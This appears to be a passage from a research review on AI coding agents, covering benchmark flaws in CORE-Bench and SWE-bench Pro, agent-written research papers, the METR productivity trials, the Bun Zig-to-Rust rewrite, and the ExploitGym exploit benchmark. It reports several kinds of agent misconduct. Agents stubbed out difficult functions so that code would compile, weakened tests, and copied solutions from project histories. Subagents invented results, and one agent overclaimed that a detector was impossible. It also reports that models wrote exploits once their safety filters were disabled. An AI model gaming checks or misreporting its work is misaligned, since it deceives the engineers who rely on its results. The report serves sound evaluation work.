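CORE-Agent is the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Code is made by Anthropic and Codex CLI by OpenAI. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, December 2025) explains how Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Carlini, who had broken Sabre, nearly doubled the model's score by running it in Claude Code. He also noticed that the benchmark was marking correct answers as wrong. Kapoor's team checked answers to eight tasks by hand and accepted them, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

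One of the grading errors came from a reasonable statistical rule. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, this interval is:

m ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 5s

If the code gives exactly the same result every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only in the last decimal place counts as wrong. When results vary, the interval can be too wide. If a randomized defense had robust accuracies of 58%, 60% and 62% in three runs, the interval would stretch from about 50% to 70%, and the photograph company would probably want a stricter test.

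Other errors favoured the agents. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks whose answers an agent could get without reproducing the paper, for instance by reading a file of saved results. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colours. The team removed 16 of the original 45 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. Scores stayed high on the revised version, and agents scored between 84% and 100% on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

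How well CORE-Agent works depends on the model. Opus 4.6 got every task right with it, and Opus 4.1 did better in it than in Claude Code. But GPT-5.4 failed 19 of the 39 revised tasks in CORE-Agent, and it solved every one of those 19 in at least one other scaffold. Two versions of Codex CLI also gave very different results with the same model. The older results on defenses call for caution too, because some of the agents' failures to get a defense into usable form in *AutoAdvExBench* may have been due to the scaffold, not to the model or the untidy code.

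CORE-Bench is easier than the company's task in other ways. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that its papers come from CodeOcean, a site for packaging research code with its data and software, which favours projects that already work. Kapoor notes that the team also left out code that takes more than 45 minutes to run, and that agents have to report only a few results from each paper. A score of 100% therefore does not contradict the finding that more than half of security artifacts did not run. Trying an agent is still cheap. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a total cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, or about $2 per paper.

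### Repairing code and rewriting it

Version conflicts used to be one of the most common reasons for failure on CORE-Bench. Nadgir and colleagues examined 56 failures by newer agents and attributed only six to dependencies. In 18 cases, mostly CORE-Agent's, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity. In 17, the agent ran out of time.

When the code broke, agents that found the cause and made a targeted repair succeeded in 95% of 269 attempts, compared with 68% of 59 attempts for agents that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. Agents may rewrite mainly when the code is hard to repair, which would exaggerate the gap, but the gap was about the same on the 26 artifacts where agents had tried both.

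The developers of many defenses never released code, so an agent would have to write the defense from the paper, which is harder than running existing code. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for researchers, that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. The paper describing a defense may also leave out a step, as Sabre's did.

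### Agents and people on the same papers

Nadgir and colleagues also compared people working with and without an agent. Five researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each researcher made five attempts by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, with a limit of three hours per attempt.

Working by hand took about 2.1 times as long as using the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts hit the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. The result matched the paper in 18 sessions with the agent and 15 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers were coauthors of the study and knew when they were using the agent, which may have affected how they worked.

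One of the papers was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defenses. The task was to rerun one of their attacks and reproduce the published accuracy of 0%. No attempt produced a usable result, with or without the agent. This is only one paper, but it is the one in the study closest to what the photograph company wants to do. The published summary doesn't give the cause, but the code's age is a plausible one, since the code is from 2018 and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on every defense written in TensorFlow 1.

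### Working experiments, rejected papers

An agent that reproduces a paper has a published number to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model can handle. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

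The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for graphics processors, and web access. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

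The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ideas too soon.

In the detector experiment, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this step "a huge leap". Security researchers make the same mistake when they conclude that a defense is robust because several attacks on it failed.

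Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer to read its draft. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the different experiment they needed. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

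Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did find a real dataset that suited the question, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But it is hard to blame the rejections on biased reviewers, because the agents' own reviewer also rejected every draft.

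As far as the team could tell, the agents reported their results honestly. They dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and the main agents caught five false or invented results from their subagents. The photograph company should therefore worry less about made-up data than about an agent drawing the wrong conclusion from real experiments.

### Dividing the work of re-testing a defense

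The company could reasonably ask an agent to install a defense and reproduce its published accuracy, with and without an attack. But this alone would not have exposed the problem with Sabre. A successful agent would have reproduced the paper's impossible results, and a benchmark like CORE-Bench would have marked them as correct.

The agent therefore needs checks for which an engineer has specified the expected results in advance. For example, it can run the attack on the undefended model, or run it with no limit on the changes it can make. These checks mostly involve running code with different settings, which agents now do well.

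The company should also limit what the agent may change. Nadgir and colleagues told their agents to fix only compatibility problems, leave the scientific logic alone, and ask for help after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. When the code implements a defense, an engineer should review every changed line, since a small repair could remove the step that provides the protection.

Asking the agent whether it succeeded won't help much. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly, the agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was only 32%. Their confidence was little or no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Engineers therefore still have to check any claimed break themselves, on the unmodified code.

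Designing a new attack is closer to the research that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and an agent may stop long before it has tried everything worthwhile. Someone who understands the defense should read the agent's log and suggest what to try next, such as using BPDA to get past a rounding step. Nobody seems to have tested whether the models that now solve CORE-Bench can use a published attack better than the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* did.

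## AI agents in large production codebases

The best agents can now install and run research code, but the photograph company also has to fit the defense into its upload server. *AutoAdvExBench* predicted that production code would be hard for agents mainly because of its size. Since then, agents have rewritten a program of more than half a million lines, and the lack of good tests may now be a bigger problem than size.

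### Working in code that is too long to read

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. At roughly ten tokens per line, a program of 500,000 lines is about 5 million tokens, five times the length of the longest prompts Google's probes had to handle. An agent therefore has to search for the code it needs and read only that.

Suppose the company asks an agent to put a filter in front of its image classifier. The agent searches the repository for the classifier's name and reads the lines around each match. It traces where the image comes from and changes a few lines. Then it runs the tests, and if any fail, it reads the error messages and tries again.

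In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) recorded how agents search code on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, which averaged 3,337 files each, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an older benchmark of real bug reports. For the 138 tasks, the original developers had changed an average of 2.5 files. In 97% of all cases, the agent opened or edited at least one file that the developers had changed. Finding all of the relevant files is harder, and this figure does not measure it.

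Searching works less well when a task depends on the whole program. The company might have a separate thumbnail service that calls the classifier by another name. A search for the first name would miss that call, and thumbnails would bypass the filter. Deleting old code is also hard because the agent has to make sure nothing else uses it. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark of 200 such tasks from 34 Python projects, found that agents struggle to remove obsolete code safely.

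### Experienced developers in million-line projects

The best-known evidence that AI has trouble with large codebases comes from a trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

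The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. With AI allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team measured the change in time as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

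After adjusting for task difficulty, the team found that using AI increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the size and complexity of the projects. The evidence on size was mostly developers' reports that AI did worse in large, complex repositories. Every project in the trial was large, so the team could not compare them with small ones. Another of the five was that the developers already knew the code very well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew more about. A third was that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down.

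A second experiment suggests that AI tools have become more useful. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

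The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If project size were the main problem, one might expect AI to save them more time than it saved the original group. Their estimated saving was smaller, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle the question. TFD (2026), a blogger, reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially.

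People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026) in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### SWE-bench Pro and its broken tasks

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro tests agents working without a human developer. An agent gets a real project as it was before a past change, with a description of the change, and has to write the code. Hidden tests check whether the new feature works and the old ones still do. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Other tasks come from private repositories, which are closer to the photograph company's code and which models are less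 likely to have seen in training.

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI's agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken. A separate review by software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249.

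Some tests required details that were not in the task description, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

These faults make the top score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed the missing details, or remembered the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

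The rise in scores probably still reflects a good deal of real progress. But the company can't conclude that an agent would complete four out of five changes to its upload server. OpenAI's percentages also cover only the 731 public tasks, so they don't measure how many of the private ones are broken.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated an entire production program from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

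Sumner ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days. In each workflow, agents did small tasks, other agents reviewed the results, and the process repeated. He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files before moving on to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two looked for errors, and another fixed them.

None of the new code worked at first. After the agents rearranged its components, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents. Once the program ran, the agents worked through the failing tests, reducing the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days.

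No single agent had to understand all of Bun, because Sumner could divide the work by file, then by compiler error, and finally by failing test. But some agents ran commands that interfered with other agents' work in the same repository. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. An agent that did this while installing a defense could leave the upload server running with no protection.

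Bun also had an unusually good test suite. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Most of the company repositories in Savenkov's collection had no automated tests.

The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after. In one case, a placeholder value that an agent left in the code reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

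Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code cannot establish that a million lines of new code work when nobody has reviewed them. Sumner did read a lot of the code, and agents reviewed all of it, but Kelley is right about the tests, which can show that the two versions behave alike only in the situations they cover. That is still very useful for a translation, which is meant to preserve the old behaviour. But a newly installed defense is supposed to change what the server does, so the company has no old version to compare it with.

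Neither Kelley nor Sumner is neutral. Kelley created Zig, which lost a prominent user. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. The timeline, the estimated cost of $165,000 and the claim that three engineers would have needed a year all come from Sumner. Willison (2026), an outside developer, found the names of 563 Rust files in Claude Code, which confirms one part of Sumner's account, that Anthropic ships the new version to its users.

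### Attacks on browsers and the Linux kernel

Agents have also attacked large programs. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (May 2026), presents a benchmark of 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw in widely used software. An agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that runs unauthorized code.

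The benchmark covers ordinary programs from 161 projects, V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and the Linux kernel. The table shows the results for the two best models, first without standard security protections and then with them:

| Software | Instances | Claude Mythos Preview | With protections | GPT-5.5 | With protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 71 (14%) | 10 |
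| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 27 (15%) | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 120 (13%) | 21 |

Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, but both models succeeded about as often on V8 as on ordinary programs. The kernel was harder. The team attributes this to many kernel flaws depending on timing, the kernel behaving differently from one version to another, and crashes leaving very little information behind. All of these make it harder for an agent to learn from a failed attempt. The team grouped the results by kind of software, not by length, so size could also play a part.

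Protections that already run in production systems, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses in memory, stopped 71% of Claude Mythos Preview's successful attacks and 83% of GPT-5.5's. CFI was not among the protections the team switched on and off. The team tested the protections only on instances that an agent had already solved without them, so the last column for each model is not a complete count of what that model could do.

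More time would also help an attacker. In a run with a six-hour limit and no protections, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 127 instances within two hours and 204 by the end.

The companies turned off their safety filters for this research, so the results show what the models can do with few restrictions. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 never succeeded. Academics designed the benchmark, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are co-authors. Anthropic helped produce the results for Claude Mythos Preview, and an Anthropic agent was the only judge of whether that model's attacks used the intended flaw.

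### Changing the documentation but not the task

The METR trial, Bun and ExploitGym differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues isolated that effect by varying one file, usually called AGENTS.md, which is like a README for agents and describes the repository and which tools and conventions to use. Four agents attempted the same tasks without the file and with a version written by an AI. On the 138 newer tasks, the agents also worked with the version written by the project's developers.

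The AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the older tasks and 2 points on the newer ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The AI-written files also increased costs by 20% or more, because agents ran more tests and read more files.

The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned a package tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant files sooner, which fits with how rarely they got lost without one.

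Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got similar results with newer models. Claude Code completed 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex completed 59% without and 57% with. The study used only 17 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Khatri calculates that it would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

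Khatri also looked at attempts that nearly succeeded. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then retried. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and a description of the repository would not have corrected that.

A specific warning may be more useful. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its instructions, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. This was only one project, and Codex was no faster with the file.

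Messy code is a separate question from missing documentation. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories. Cleaning up code also changes its comments, so the researchers ran a further comparison with the comments made as similar as possible. Agents still did different amounts of work on the two versions, and the paper concludes that comments were not the cause. That conclusion seems too strong, because the measured difference changed from +1.2% to −18.0% when the comments were made similar. Comments may have hidden part of the effect of the code itself.

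Agents may also do better on popular open-source projects than on a private upload server because the models learned those projects during training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test for this, which changes a repository's appearance at four levels while keeping the task the same. The test then makes the same changes to tasks that appeared after the models' release. If the changes hurt agents on the old tasks but not on the new ones, the agents were probably relying on memory.

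These experiments don't show that a company can do without documentation. The repositories in Gloaguen's and Khatri's studies had working tests and were in Python, a language the models know well. If the photograph company's thumbnail service has an odd name that only two employees remember, an agent may need documentation that gives the name.

### What a passing test can miss

Tests may matter more than documentation because an agent can run them to find its mistakes. They were central to the Bun rewrite, but nobody repeated the rewrite without them, so we don't know how much they contributed. An agent can also pass the tests and still break something they don't cover.

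In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined changes that agents had made to speed up software and reran 30 that the projects' maintainers had accepted. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered.

Agents changed the tests in 37% of the wider set of 1,262 performance fixes. This is often legitimate, since new code needs new tests. But an agent that can edit the tests can also make a failing test pass by weakening it, so the photograph company should keep its most important tests where the agent can't change them.

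Before an agent installs the filter, an engineer could write two tests. The first would send ordinary photographs in every supported format through the upload server and the thumbnail service. The second would send an attacked image by both routes and check that it reaches the filter each time. After the agent installs the filter, the engineer should switch it off and confirm that the second test fails.
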